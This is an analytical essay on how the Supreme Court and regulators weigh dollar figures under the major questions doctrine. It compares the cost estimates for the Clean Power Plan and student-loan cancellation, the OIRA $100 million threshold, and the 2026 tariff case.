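| Up to $480 billion | Industry consultants, for the proposal | Total net cost, in present value | 2017 to 2031 |
| At least $1 trillion in 2009 dollars | Energy Information Administration, for the proposal | Lost GDP, apparently a running total | Up to 2040 |

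### Putting the figures on the same footing

Much of the sixtyfold gap between the two sides' figures, $480 billion and $8 billion, disappears when both cover the same years and use present value.

A cost due in ten years is less of a burden than the same cost today, because the payer can invest the money in the meantime. To allow for this, economists divide each cost due in *t* years by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is a yearly discount rate, and add up the results to get the present value. For a cost *C* at the end of each of *n* years, the present value is *C* × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*] / *r*.

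Suppose the plan had cost $8 billion in every year from 2017 to 2031. The undiscounted total is 15 × $8 billion, or $120 billion. The present value is about $95.5 billion at a discount rate of 3 percent and about $72.9 billion at 7 percent. Federal agencies commonly used both rates at the time. The $480 billion is about five times EPA's figure at 3 percent and between six and seven times at 7 percent. Roberts did not say which rate his sources used, so readers cannot tell from his memo alone which comparison is fairer.

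This calculation understates the gap between the two estimates, because EPA did not expect the plan to cost $8 billion in its early years. A rough alternative is to assume costs of $3 billion a year until 2025, rising evenly to $8.4 billion in 2030 and staying there in 2031. That comes to about $67 billion undiscounted, or $50 billion discounted at 3 percent. On these assumptions, the $480 billion is more than nine times the discounted total.

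The arithmetic therefore leaves a real disagreement, which a judge has no quick way to settle. The industry groups wanted a high number, and EPA wanted a low one because it had to defend its rule in court. EPA's estimate had at least gone through public comment, where opponents could attack its assumptions.

### The 2016 stay

The justices cited the $480 billion while deciding whether to grant a stay, which suspends a rule while courts consider whether it is lawful, and not to show that the case raised a major question. To get a stay, challengers normally have to show, among other things, that they will suffer irreparable harm while they wait for a ruling. Six justices exchanged the published memos over five days. The Court then granted the stay 5–4 in a single paragraph that gave no reasons.

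Roberts argued that power companies had to change their business plans immediately to meet limits that began in 2022, and that nobody would undo a new plant once it was built. He also cited EPA's rule on mercury from power plants. A day after the Court ruled against it in June 2015, an EPA official wrote that most plants already complied or were close to complying. Roberts took this to mean that the agency had carried out a program the Court had found unlawful. Justice Samuel Alito warned that if this happened again, the Court's eventual opinion would be "a mere postscript".

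Goffman replies that the mercury case was a poor comparison. The Court had faulted EPA for ignoring cost when it first decided to regulate, but had not reviewed the emission limits that plants were spending money to meet. The mercury rule also gave plants three years to comply, while the Clean Power Plan gave them more than six.

Justices Breyer, Kagan and Sotomayor thought the harm was too distant to justify a stay. States could easily get two more years to submit their plans, and Kagan noted that the rule called for a reduction of only 1 percent in 2022. Breyer proposed denying the stay and letting the challengers return after the appeals court ruled.

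The $480 billion was a weak answer to this objection because it covered costs through 2031, while Roberts expected the Court to decide in 2018 or a little later. The cost relevant to a stay was whatever companies would irrevocably spend before that decision. Long construction times would bring some of the spending forward, but most of a fifteen-year total would still come after it.

Jonathan Adler, a law professor, makes the same kind of argument about the plan's benefits. *Leaked memos show Supreme Court ignored climate dangers in Obama regs fight* (Guillén, 2026) reports that he was not surprised that the justices left climate damage out of their memos, since delaying the plan by a few months would have done little to the climate. That is reasonable, but by the same reasoning, only the costs during the delay matter.

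The justices argued over using EPA's own model to estimate near-term costs. It projected that power companies would have 203 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity in 2016 with the plan and 214 without it, a difference of about 5 percent. The government said the model was too simplified to predict closures so soon, and Sotomayor observed that no challenger had named a real plant in immediate danger. Alito answered that EPA could not use the model to justify the rule's costs and benefits and then reject it as evidence of harm. He was right to demand consistency, but a model can be reasonable over fifteen years and still predict the next twelve months poorly.

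The published papers renewed the argument over how the Court used its evidence. Vladeck (2026), in *221. Chief Justice Roberts and the Clean Power Plan*, criticizes Roberts for relying on material from outside any court record, including the cost studies, and for ignoring the harm a stay would do to the government's side. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, defends the stay and points out that the challengers' briefs had already raised the danger of compliance before judicial review. This answers Vladeck's objection to the use of EPA's public statements about compliance, but not his objection to the use of the cost studies.

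### What would have happened anyway

David Doniger goes further in *New York Times Shadow Docket Papers Show Flimsy Foundations*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. He argues that both the 2016 stay and the 2022 decision rested on a false belief that the plan would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He writes, "The actual cost? Zero." Doniger is a lawyer for the environmental group NRDC and represented it in the case, defending the plan.

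His evidence is that the power industry met EPA's 2030 target in 2019 because gas and renewables had become cheaper than coal. Justice Kagan similarly wrote in her 2022 dissent that "market forces alone" had brought the industry to the plan's nationwide target. Vinson & Elkins' *What Does the Supreme Court's Recent Decision on Climate Regulation Mean* quotes this passage in advising energy companies that the ruling would have little immediate effect on emissions.

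The dispute is about the baseline, the forecast of what would have happened without the rule. Analysts measure a rule's cost against that forecast. If they expect coal to stay cheap, they will attribute the whole expense of replacing it to the rule, but the rule costs little if coal plants are going to close anyway. EPA had itself written that the plan was consistent with trends already under way in electricity generation, but Doniger thinks its estimate was still too high because the market moved faster than the agency expected.

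The outcome is strong evidence against the $480 billion figure, but it doesn't establish that the cost would have been zero. The country reached the national target without the plan, and because the plan never operated, there is no record of what it would have cost. Its limits applied state by state, so some states might still have had to pay for reductions that the market did not deliver. The plan would also have stopped emissions from rising again after 2019, which could have become expensive if gas prices had gone up. Utilities did spend a great deal of money on the switch, but not because of this rule.

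Doniger also misdescribes the 2022 decision when he says its only mention of cost was a vague reference to "billions" in Justice Gorsuch's concurrence. Roberts did drop the $480 billion figure, but his majority opinion cites EPA's projection of billions of dollars in costs and the projected trillion-dollar loss of GDP. Roberts wrote that these projections "were never tested" because the plan never went into effect. That is true of the plan's costs, but by 2022 the baseline behind them could be checked against actual market conditions, and Roberts did not discuss the result.

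### Subtracting the benefits

According to Doniger, Kagan was the only justice to mention the plan's benefits. Doniger puts EPA's estimate of the health and climate benefits at up to $54 billion a year, while Guillén puts it at $55 billion to $93 billion a year by 2030. The ranges probably differ because EPA published one estimate with its proposal and another with the final rule. The top of either range is more than six times the highest yearly cost. The plan was therefore expensive in gross terms, which count only the costs, but the country would have come out ahead once the benefits were subtracted to give a net figure.

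Roberts's "net costs" of $480 billion did not account for the value of better health. Guillén describes the sum as an increase in the cost of the energy system, so the analysts had presumably subtracted savings within that system, such as coal that utilities no longer had to buy. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, whom Guillén interviewed, found the omission hard to accept from a Court that had criticized EPA a few months earlier for failing to weigh costs in the mercury case.

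The majority answers that the doctrine determines who decides, and leaves that decision-maker to judge whether a rule is wise. Roberts accepted at the end of his opinion that the plan might be sensible, but wrote that a decision "of such magnitude and consequence rests with Congress itself". Anyone who opposes an agency can make this argument. Within two weeks, lawyers for the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear had quoted the same words in their *FRAP 28(j) Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2022) to oppose a license to store nuclear waste.

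Kevin Bromberg, a retired Small Business Administration official, makes a similar reply to Doniger in Notice & Comment's *Response to David Doniger Regarding the Supreme Court*. He complains that Doniger discusses only cost, not whether EPA had the authority to issue the rule. However, Bromberg agrees with most of Vladeck's criticism of the Court's stay.

The majority has the better argument on the narrow question of size. Subtracting benefits would make a rule with $100 billion of costs and $100 billion of benefits look as minor as a rule that did nothing, though Congress would care more about the first. Large benefits make a decision more important, and projected gains would also count toward significance in the tariff case. But this reasoning also means a judge should list the benefits along with the costs. Listing higher prices and lost jobs without mentioning better health suggests that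 a rule is bad as well as big, and the majority said it was not judging whether the rule was bad.

Cost is also ambiguous evidence of what Congress wanted. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to consider cost when it chooses the best system, so Congress expected some expense. Robert Percival, an environmental law professor whom Guillén also interviewed, says more broadly that Congress gave EPA the job of protecting air quality nationwide, so the high cost is no surprise.

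### Five questions to put to any figure

A judge, or anyone else who has to rely on an estimate, can ask:

- Who produced the figure, who paid for it, and did opponents have a chance to challenge it?
- What baseline does it use, and what did the analysts assume would happen without the action?
- Which years does it cover, and is it a yearly amount, a plain total or a present value?
- Is it gross or net, and if it is net, what did the analysts subtract?
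- Is it a forecast or a record of money already spent, and if it is a forecast, has anything happened since to test it?

Two more estimates of the Clean Power Plan's cost show why the questions have to be asked separately. The Texas Public Policy Foundation put the cost at $7.2 billion a year and more than $30 billion in total. Although the foundation opposed the plan, its yearly figure falls within EPA's range for 2030. The total would cover only a little over four years at that rate, so a reader needs to know which years the foundation included. The Heritage Foundation's *Supreme Court's Ruling in West Virginia v. EPA Delivers Win for Self-Government*, also by an opponent, estimates "trillions of dollars in damage" and no environmental benefit. It applies that estimate both to the 2015 plan and to a possible successor that EPA had not yet written, so there is no definite rule whose cost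 a reader could check.

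## Choosing a yardstick: earlier cases, budgets and fixed dollar lines

Even a judge who trusts an estimate needs something to compare it with before calling it large. A yearly cost of $10 billion is about a thirtieth of one percent of American output, yet it could put a small industry out of business. Judges have compared dollar amounts with the figures in earlier cases, the federal budget, the whole economy, the industry affected and the agency's own past actions. The Supreme Court has never ranked these yardsticks, and its own cases rank differently by size depending on which one a judge uses.

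Presidents and Congress have mostly used a fixed dollar line instead. Since 1981 they have required extra review of rules with an annual effect of $100 million or more, a tiny amount compared with those in the major questions cases.

### Ten times the eviction ban and a third of the budget

In *Biden v. Nebraska*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court that the loan program's cost, which Wharton estimated at $469 billion to $519 billion, was ten times the economic impact in the eviction case and "nearly one-third" of the government's $1.7 trillion in annual discretionary spending.

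The comparison with the eviction case is accurate, since the Wharton range is 9.4 to 10.4 times the $50 billion figure for that ban. Lam (2024), in *Economic Significance in the Major Questions Doctrine*, puts the rental aid behind that figure at $46.5 billion, which raises the ratio to between 10.1 and 11.2.

Mark Pittman, a federal trial judge in Texas, had used the same benchmark less carefully in 2022. Jonas reports that Pittman put the cost of the loan program at $400 billion and called this "20 times more" than the amount in the eviction case. That amount was $50 billion, so the correct multiple is eight. The mistake probably didn't affect the ruling, because eight is also a large multiple, but it suggests that Pittman used the ratio for emphasis.

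Earlier cases have a more basic weakness as a yardstick. In 2021 the Court accepted $50 billion as significant, but it did not say that a smaller amount would be insignificant. A judge can therefore be confident that a $500 billion program is significant, but the decision gives almost no guidance on one that costs $5 billion.

Roberts's budget comparison makes the loan program look relatively large. The Wharton range is 27.6 to 30.5 percent of $1.7 trillion, and a full third would be about $567 billion. Discretionary spending is also only the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, so it excludes Social Security, most of Medicare and interest on the debt. The government spent about $6.3 trillion in total in 2022, and the loan program's estimated cost is 7 or 8 percent of that.

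Roberts had a reason to prefer the smaller total, since he was arguing that the Secretary had bypassed Congress's control of spending. But he was comparing a one-time cost with a yearly budget. Spread evenly over ten years of missed repayments, the loss to taxpayers would have been about 3 percent of discretionary spending each year.

The $1.6 trillion that borrowers owed in federal student loans, which Roberts cited elsewhere in the opinion, would have been a better denominator. The plan to cancel $430 billion would have eliminated about 27 percent of that debt. This ratio compares debt with debt and measures how far the Secretary would have changed the program that Congress had put in his charge.

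### Shares of an industry and departures from habit

Breyer's 1986 examples measured importance within the field of labor relations, and the Supreme Court did something similar in *MCI Telecommunications v. AT&T* (1994). The Federal Communications Commission could "modify" a requirement that telephone companies file their prices with it, and it used this power to excuse every long-distance company except AT&T. According to Lam, the policy covered 12 companies in 1982 and 482 a decade later. The statute allowed general exceptions only for "special" circumstances, and the Court doubted that a condition shared by 40 percent of long-distance customers could be special. The agency lost, even though, as Jonas observes, the public had little interest in how telephone companies filed their prices.

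Measuring a rule's cost against the industry it regulates can reveal burdens that are too small to show in national figures. The rule in *Loper Bright* made fishing companies pay for federal observers on their boats. Lam puts the cost at $710 a day, or 20 percent of revenues, which is heavy for a boat's owner but negligible for the national economy. The Court did not treat the rule as a major question.

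The result also depends on how broadly a judge defines the industry. The Clean Power Plan would have had a large effect on coal-fired power plants, a smaller one on electricity generation as a whole, and an even smaller one on the energy industry.

In a 2017 dissent about rules for internet providers, Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, listed the money at stake for "regulated and affected parties" and the overall impact on the economy as separate factors in deciding whether a rule is major. His other two factors were the number of people affected and how much attention Congress and the public had given the issue. He did not say how to weigh the four factors, and he conceded that the test had a "know it when you see it" quality.

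A judge can also compare an action with what the same agency has done before. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring in *Nebraska*, argued that a clerk sent to buy apples for a grocer who usually keeps 200 in stock has no authority to buy 1,000. The sum is trivial, but the purchase is five times the usual stock. This yardstick has the advantage of adjusting to the size of the organization.

Roberts relied on the same idea when he called earlier uses of the HEROES Act "extremely modest and narrow in scope". In 2003, for instance, the Secretary of Education issued two dozen waivers and modifications, most of them procedural. Only one earlier use concerned loan cancellation, and it merely relaxed a rule that borrowers in public service had to work without interruption.

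However, the result depends on which past actions a judge counts. During the pandemic, Secretaries of Education suspended payments and interest on federally held student loans, partly because Congress required it and partly under the HEROES Act. If $1.6 trillion of loans carried interest at an average of 4 percent, a one-year suspension would cost $64 billion. Cancelling $430 billion has no precedent among the paperwork waivers of 2003, but it is only about seven times the cost of suspending interest for a year at that rate. Roberts set the suspensions aside in a footnote, saying that a challenge to them might involve different considerations.

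Any large-scale use of emergency powers also looks unusual by this measure, because large emergencies are rare. An unusual action is therefore weaker evidence of overreach under an emergency law than under a law the agency applies routinely.

### The cases as shares of national output

National output has a clear advantage as a denominator because neither side in a lawsuit can redefine it. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, American GDP was about $13.8 trillion in 2006, $17.6 trillion in 2014, $18.3 trillion in 2015, $23.7 trillion in 2021, $26.0 trillion in 2022 and $27.7 trillion in 2023. The table divides each sum by GDP in the year of the decision, except for the lost output in *West Virginia*.

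It also includes *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), in which the Court blocked a rule that would have required employers with at least 100 workers to have them vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The Court cited "billions of dollars in unrecoverable compliance costs".

| Case | Sum | Share of GDP | People or businesses reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gonzales* (2006) | $380 million a year, on Jonas's assumptions | 0.003% | 38 patients in a year |
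| *Utility Air* (2014) | $147 billion in permitting costs | 0.8% | About 6.1 million sources of pollution |
| *King* (2015) | "Billions" a year, so at least $2 billion | 0.01% or more | "Millions" of insurance customers |
| *Alabama Realtors* (2021) | Nearly $50 billion | 0.2% | 6 million to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Billions", so at least $2 billion | 0.01% or more | 84.2 million workers |
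| *West Virginia* (2022), EPA's cost for 2030 | $5.1 billion to $8.4 billion a year | 0.02% to 0.03% | Power companies directly; their customers indirectly |
| *West Virginia* (2022), lost output | $1 trillion over about 25 years | About 0.25% a year, against output in the mid-2010s | As above |
| *Nebraska* (2023) | $469 billion to $519 billion | 1.7% to 1.9% | 43 million borrowers |

The shares are only roughly comparable because some of the sums are yearly and others are totals. *Utility Air* and *Nebraska* would rank lower if their costs were spread over several years.

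By share of output, the loan program ranks first and the pollution permits second. The vaccination rule ranks near the bottom unless its cost, given only as "billions," was very high. But it ranks first by number of people, since it covered nearly twice as many workers as the loan program had borrowers. *West Virginia* ranks above or below the eviction ban depending on whether a judge uses lost output or EPA's estimate of compliance costs.

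Dividing each sum by the number of people or sources affected changes the order again. The permits would have cost about $24,000 per source, and the loan program would have cost taxpayers $11,000 to $12,000 per borrower. The eviction figure comes to $3,000 to $8,000 per tenant at risk. *Gonzales*, the smallest case by every other measure, is now the largest, because Jonas's calculation values each life at $10 million.

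In *Nebraska*, Roberts saw "no serious dispute" that the Secretary was claiming control over "a significant portion of the American economy", a phrase the Court often uses. That portion was under 2 percent of one year's output, even though it was the largest in the table. The phrase therefore makes more sense as a description of an industry or a group of people than as a share of GDP.

### The $100 million line

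In 1981, President Reagan ordered agencies to analyze in detail the costs and benefits of each "major" rule, meaning mainly one with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, reviewed the analyses. President Clinton replaced the order in 1993 but kept the figure, and Congress then wrote it into statutes, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group.

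Neither Clinton nor Congress relied on money alone. Under the 1993 order, OIRA can also review a cheaper rule if it conflicts with another agency's work, changes the budget of a benefit program or raises new legal or policy issues. In the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress defined a major rule as one that meets any of three tests:

- an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more
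- a major increase in costs or prices, for instance for consumers or a particular industry
- significant adverse effects on competition, employment, investment, productivity or innovation.

Only the first of these has a dollar figure. It counts any "effect", so transfers and benefits can put a rule over the threshold as easily as compliance costs can.

The consequences of crossing the line are mild. *OIRA Avoidance* (Cohen 2011) explains that a major rule generally cannot take effect until 60 days after the agency sends it to Congress, twice the usual wait. Congress can overturn any rule, major or not, by passing a resolution that the President signs or by overriding a veto, but the rule stands if Congress does nothing.

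The REINS Act ("Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny") would reverse that default. A major rule would not take effect unless both houses of Congress approved it. The House passed versions in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but none became law.

REINS would make the $100 million line work much like the major questions doctrine, since an agency would need Congress to approve the particular action. But the $50 billion eviction figure is 500 times that amount. Jonas offers *Gonzales* as a case with almost no economic significance, yet even his deliberately generous assumptions put it at nearly four times the line. A threshold that low may be reasonable for deciding which rules deserve careful analysis, but it is poor evidence of which decisions Congress would have refused to delegate.

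### What inflation did to it

Reagan's order did not index its dollar threshold to inflation. Legal Planet's *Bracket Creep at OIRA* (2022) calls this an error that "should make an economist blush", because it brings more and more minor rules under review.

Consumer prices in 2025 were about three and a half times as high as in 1981, so the original $100 million threshold would be roughly $350 million in 2025 dollars. Because the economy has grown faster than prices, keeping the threshold at its 1981 share of GDP, about 0.003 percent, would now require more than $900 million.

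President Biden raised the threshold in the executive order to $200 million in 2023 and told OIRA to adjust it every three years for changes in GDP. The increase almost exactly made up for inflation since Clinton's 1993 order, but not since 1981, when about $60 million had the same purchasing power. Biden could not change the threshold in the Congressional Review Act by executive order, so agencies had to work with both figures for two years.

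President Trump restored the $100 million line in 2025, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Economically significant rules*. The institute, which campaigns against regulation, counts 243 rules at or above that line in the Trump administration's pipeline. Agencies had recently completed 40 of them, were actively working on 148, and planned the other 55 for the long term. When the line was $200 million, the institute counted 304 rules in 2023 and 222 in Biden's final year.

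The total was lower than in 2023, even though halving the dollar line should have brought in more rules. The number of rules an administration wants to write evidently matters as much as where the line is. Many of the 243 rules would remove regulations. These count too, because the test measures the size of an effect, whether or not it is a burden.

### Whether agencies stay under the line

An agency that wants to avoid review has a reason to estimate a cost of $95 million instead of $105 million. Mendelson and Wiener (2014) list understating a rule's impact and splitting it into smaller rules among the possible tactics. Donald Arbuckle, a former acting head of OIRA, told Cohen that agencies had done both. He said EPA was particularly skilled at choosing the low end of a range of costs.

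An agency can also make the cost harder to calculate. In the 1980s the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to separate abortion services from federally funded family planning programs. Commenters said the cost called for a full analysis. The department replaced its fixed requirement with a test that weighed several factors, then argued that the cost was too speculative to trigger a full analysis.

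Cohen looked for this behavior in the records of EPA, the Department of the Interior and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration from 2000 to 2010, comparing how an agency first classified each rule in its published plans with the rule's classification after OIRA became involved. EPA initially underestimated the economic significance of 16 of the 78 different rules it sent to OIRA, or 20.5 percent.

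This is suggestive but weak evidence of deliberate avoidance. Cohen acknowledges that an agency may have miscalculated or disagreed with OIRA in good faith. The method also misses every rule that an agency successfully hid from OIRA. Sally Katzen, who ran OIRA under Clinton, was more charitable and thought agencies mostly made mistakes. She also recalled that when her office checked in 1993, few rules were close to $100 million. Most were either well below it or in the hundreds of millions, so small adjustments would rarely have moved a rule across the line.

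Cost estimates made in good faith also change a lot. The Cato Institute published a review of 160 final rules from 2012 and 2013, in which the estimated cost rose by an average of $137.1 million between the proposal and the final version. That average increase is larger than the dollar line, though a few very expensive rules can dominate an average.

A better test would look for bunching, an unusually large number of estimates just below the line. Dharmapala (2022) ran this kind of test on company values. Important parts of American securities law, including much of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, apply only to companies whose shares held by outside investors are worth at least $75 million. Dharmapala collected these values from company filings for 1993 to 2015 and compared the number of companies just under $75 million with the number a smooth curve would predict. Dharmapala detected no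 bunching before the 2002 law and a modest but statistically significant amount after it.

The size of the bunching can also indicate how much a rule costs the companies that avoid it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) describes a study that used bunching this way at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. The same method would work for agencies if enough rules had published estimates near the $100 million line. Cohen's count of changed classifications cannot show bunching because it does not record how far each estimate was from that line.

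### "Billions of dollars", or no line at all

Jonas argues that the Supreme Court "has largely settled on a 'billions of dollars' threshold" for economic significance, taking the dollar phrase from *King v. Burwell*. He wants courts to measure political significance just as concretely, using evidence such as polls, public comments and the number of bills in Congress. Legislators and agencies need to know in advance which questions are major. He expects past cases to build up into benchmarks.

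Jonas's claim mostly holds as a description of the sums the justices have cited. Every case in the table except *Gonzales* involved at least billions of dollars by at least one estimate, and he accepts that *Gonzales* falls below the threshold. But he wrongly describes the money in *King* as private spending on health insurance, when Roberts was referring to the government's tax credits.

The threshold is much less useful for deciding new cases. "Billions" covers $2 billion to $999 billion, so it does not separate the loan program from a rule that costs less than a hundredth as much. Jonas himself raises a similar problem when he asks whether a hypothetical FDA ban on energy drinks under a vague statute, which would involve billions of dollars, would really be a matter of vast significance.

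Lam, a lawyer and economist at the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reviewed the economic facts in the same cases and reached the opposite conclusion. She argues that courts should not adopt any monetary line, whether for compliance costs or the effect on an industry. She would have them consider the size of the industry, the number of people affected and the wider consequences. In her view, the executive branch's thresholds are useful for reference but do not bind judges.

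The table supports her on this point. A line at 0.2 percent of GDP would include the eviction ban but, on EPA's figures, exclude the Clean Power Plan. A line at 0.01 percent would include both, but that is only about $3 billion a year in today's economy, and a routine adjustment to a large benefit program could exceed it.

Counting people instead of dollars would not solve the problem. On the day the Court blocked the vaccination rule for large employers, it allowed another vaccination rule in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) that covered about 10 million healthcare workers, more than the number of pollution sources in *Utility Air*. The government won because Congress had let the health secretary set safety conditions for hospitals that take federal money.

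Jonas's threshold is still somewhat useful as a minimum. If a rule would cost less than a billion dollars, a judge can reasonably disregard the cost and ask whether anything else makes the question major, as the Court did in *Gonzales*. Above that level, a judge can learn little from the amount without comparing it with the industry, the program and the agency's past practice. Lam's approach allows for those comparisons, but an agency can't use it to predict the result before writing a rule.

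Lam proposes that Congress write explicit thresholds into its statutes. These would give agencies clear warning and would be better evidence of what Congress wanted than a limit that judges invented later. But fixed statutory numbers can also cause problems, as the tonnage thresholds in *Utility Air* did. Congress had chosen them with other pollutants in mind, and EPA could not change them.

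## Deciding how much a large sum proves

A sum can be enormous by every measure without settling the legal question. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the 2026 tariff case, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices agreed that the President's tariffs had major economic and political significance. Three of the six concluded that the statute he used gave him no power to impose them, and the other three concluded that it clearly did. The remaining three justices ruled against him without relying on the major questions doctrine.

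Some judges and scholars treat a large sum as a reason to demand clear authorization, while others think it should not change how a court reads a statute.

### How much weight each view gives to money

Justice Neil Gorsuch gives money the most weight. Concurring in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, he listed three situations in which an agency must show clear authorization:

- It claims the power to resolve a matter of great political significance.
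- It seeks to regulate a significant portion of the American economy, or to require "billions of dollars in spending" by private people or firms.
- It intrudes into an area that traditionally belongs to the states.

Justice Gorsuch's concurrence in *West Virginia v. EPA* lists regulating a significant portion of the economy and requiring billions of dollars in private spending as separate triggers, so a large enough cost to private parties appears to be sufficient. He took the phrase about billions from *King v. Burwell*, which concerned public spending, but his version covers compliance costs and leaves out transfers of public money. The student loan cancellation, for example, required no private spending, so it could qualify on economic grounds only as regulation of a significant portion of the economy.

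Even for Gorsuch, the sum only determines whether the agency must show clear authorization. To decide whether it has done so, he considers whether the agency is using an old statute in a new way, how it has read the statute in the past, whether the action fits its expertise, and whether it relies on vague or minor provisions. None of these factors involves money. Justice Brett Kavanaugh used essentially the same list in his dissent in the tariff case.

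Under Kavanaugh's four-factor test, from the 2017 internet case, money is one factor in deciding whether a rule is major. A judge applying the test could find that a costly rule is not major because it affects few people and has attracted little attention.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett treats size as part of the context in which an ordinary reader would understand a statute. Such a reader expects Congress to make the "big-time policy calls" itself, and so doubts that it would delegate one in a few general words. But Barrett wrote in the tariff case that "less obvious" clues can be enough without unusually explicit language, and that judges should not reject the most natural reading of a statute merely because they would prefer Congress to make the decision. Gorsuch replied that he could not tell how much skepticism this required. His complaint is fair, since a judge who treats size as context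 still has to decide how much weight to give it.

Gorod, Frazelle and Rowell (2023), in *Major Questions*, argue that economic and political significance, "however great", is necessary but never sufficient to trigger the doctrine. They read the cases as also requiring signs that the agency is trying to transform its own authority, such as a novel claim or a poor fit with the rest of the statute. They work for the Constitutional Accountability Center, a progressive legal group, and want courts to use the doctrine sparingly. They count at most eleven Supreme Court decisions that used some version of it, while an earlier study they cite found more than 1,000 cases about agencies' readings of statutes between 1983 and 2006.

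Justice Elena Kagan rejects any requirement of special clarity. She reads a statute's words in context, with a "modicum of common sense" about how Congress usually delegates. That includes asking whether Congress has ever granted such a power or would be likely to. A huge sum could affect her answer, but she would not require stronger statutory support than for any other agency action.

### Cases that separate money from the other signs

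These views are hard to tell apart when an agency's claim is both novel and very expensive, and easier to compare when it is only one of the two.

On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court ruled on two federal COVID-19 vaccination rules with large estimated costs. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) estimated that its vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers would cost nearly $3 billion. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid estimated that its rule for health workers would cost about $1.4 billion in the first year. The Court blocked the OSHA rule by six votes to three in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* and allowed the health-worker rule by five votes to four in *Biden v. Missouri*. Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities.

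Both rules cost billions, and the one that survived cost more per covered worker, at roughly $140 against $36 for OSHA's. The justices were more interested in what each agency normally does than in cost. OSHA sets standards for dangers at work, and the majority thought COVID-19 was mostly a danger of daily life, since people could also catch it at home, in school or at a sports event. OSHA had never adopted a rule of this kind in its half century. The health secretary, by contrast, had long set conditions that hospitals must meet to protect patients, including measures against infection, and health workers were used to vaccination requirements.

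In the OSHA opinion, the justices mentioned the billions in compliance costs only when considering the harm of leaving the rule in force during the litigation. They noted these costs and the risk that workers would quit, alongside the government's estimate that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives, but said that weighing such tradeoffs was not their job. To show that the rule was significant, they relied on the 84 million people it covered and its intrusion into their lives and health.

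*Missouri* can be read to mean either that the health rule was not major or that it was major but Congress had clearly authorized it. Kavanaugh, who voted to allow the rule, cited the case in his tariff dissent to support the view that general words can satisfy the doctrine. On either reading, a cost of more than a billion dollars did not keep the Court from allowing a rule that fit the agency's established role.

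In *Gonzales v. Oregon*, the justices cited no sum of money. The Attorney General had announced in 2001 that assisted suicide was not a "legitimate medical purpose" for prescribing drugs under federal law. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for six justices, reasoned that the statute divided authority between the Attorney General and the health secretary, who had the medical expertise. He added that the national debate over assisted suicide made it even less plausible that Congress had granted the Attorney General this power indirectly.

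*Gonzales* fits Gorsuch's list because political significance is a separate trigger there, but Gorod and colleagues can explain the case only if very great political significance makes up for the lack of economic significance.

Congress often delegates decisions worth billions, as it does in Medicare. Each year, the agency that runs Medicare sets payment rates for hospitals, doctors and insurers under formulas and conditions in the statute. In April 2025, it set rates that would raise the government's payments to private Medicare plans by more than $25 billion in 2026. That is about half the $50 billion that the Supreme Court cited against the eviction ban, but Congress had assigned the agency the job of setting these rates.

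Disputes over these payments reach the Supreme Court. In *American Hospital Association v. Becerra* (2022), the health department had cut drug payments to certain hospitals by about $1.6 billion a year. Kavanaugh, a strong supporter of the major questions doctrine, wrote for a unanimous Court that the cut was unlawful, without using the doctrine. The statute allowed the department to pay one group of hospitals less than another only if it had first surveyed what hospitals paid for the drugs, and it had not conducted a survey.

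A large sum is evidence that Congress did not delegate a decision only to the extent that Congress withholds decisions of that size more often than it delegates them. Congress routinely delegates decisions that large when agencies set Medicare payment rates. A judge who knew only that an action would move $2 billion could therefore infer very little about whether Congress had authorized it.

In *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024), a restaurant operator challenged a rule that denied employers an overtime exemption for most salaried staff earning less than $684 a week. The appeals court reasoned that the Supreme Court's cases suggest a threshold of billions of dollars, and that this rule fell short because its impact was in the hundreds of millions. The sum affected the court's analysis, but the result would probably have been the same without it, because Congress had told the department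 to define which employees were exempt, and the department had used minimum salaries to do so since 1938.

In the 2017 internet case, Kavanaugh called the rule's financial impact "staggering". Two of his colleagues answered that the rule was lawful even if it was major, because the Supreme Court had already interpreted the statute as giving the agency the necessary authority.

These cases support Gorod and colleagues' claim that a large sum alone is not enough to trigger the doctrine. Gorsuch's trigger of billions in private spending would require clear authorization for much ordinary regulation, although an agency doing its usual work could often show that authorization. Barrett's and Kagan's approaches fit all the results, but partly because neither requires a judge to give money any particular weight.

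### The tariffs and the three camps

The tariff case involved larger sums than any earlier case, and the claim of power was also new. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring a national emergency. Among other things, he may "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, though sixteen other words separate the two quoted terms in the statute.

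In early 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He imposed tariffs of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico, 10 percent on most goods from China, and at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, the government collected more than $200 billion from importers while the tariffs were in effect.

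Small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Roberts, writing for the majority, relied mainly on these points:

- The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and a tariff is a tax. The government conceded that the President has no tariff power of his own in peacetime.
- Congress lets many agencies "regulate" things, but the government could not identify any statute in which that word includes a power to tax.
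- IEEPA uses the same word for exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.
- The statute lists eight other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and none of them concerns raising revenue.

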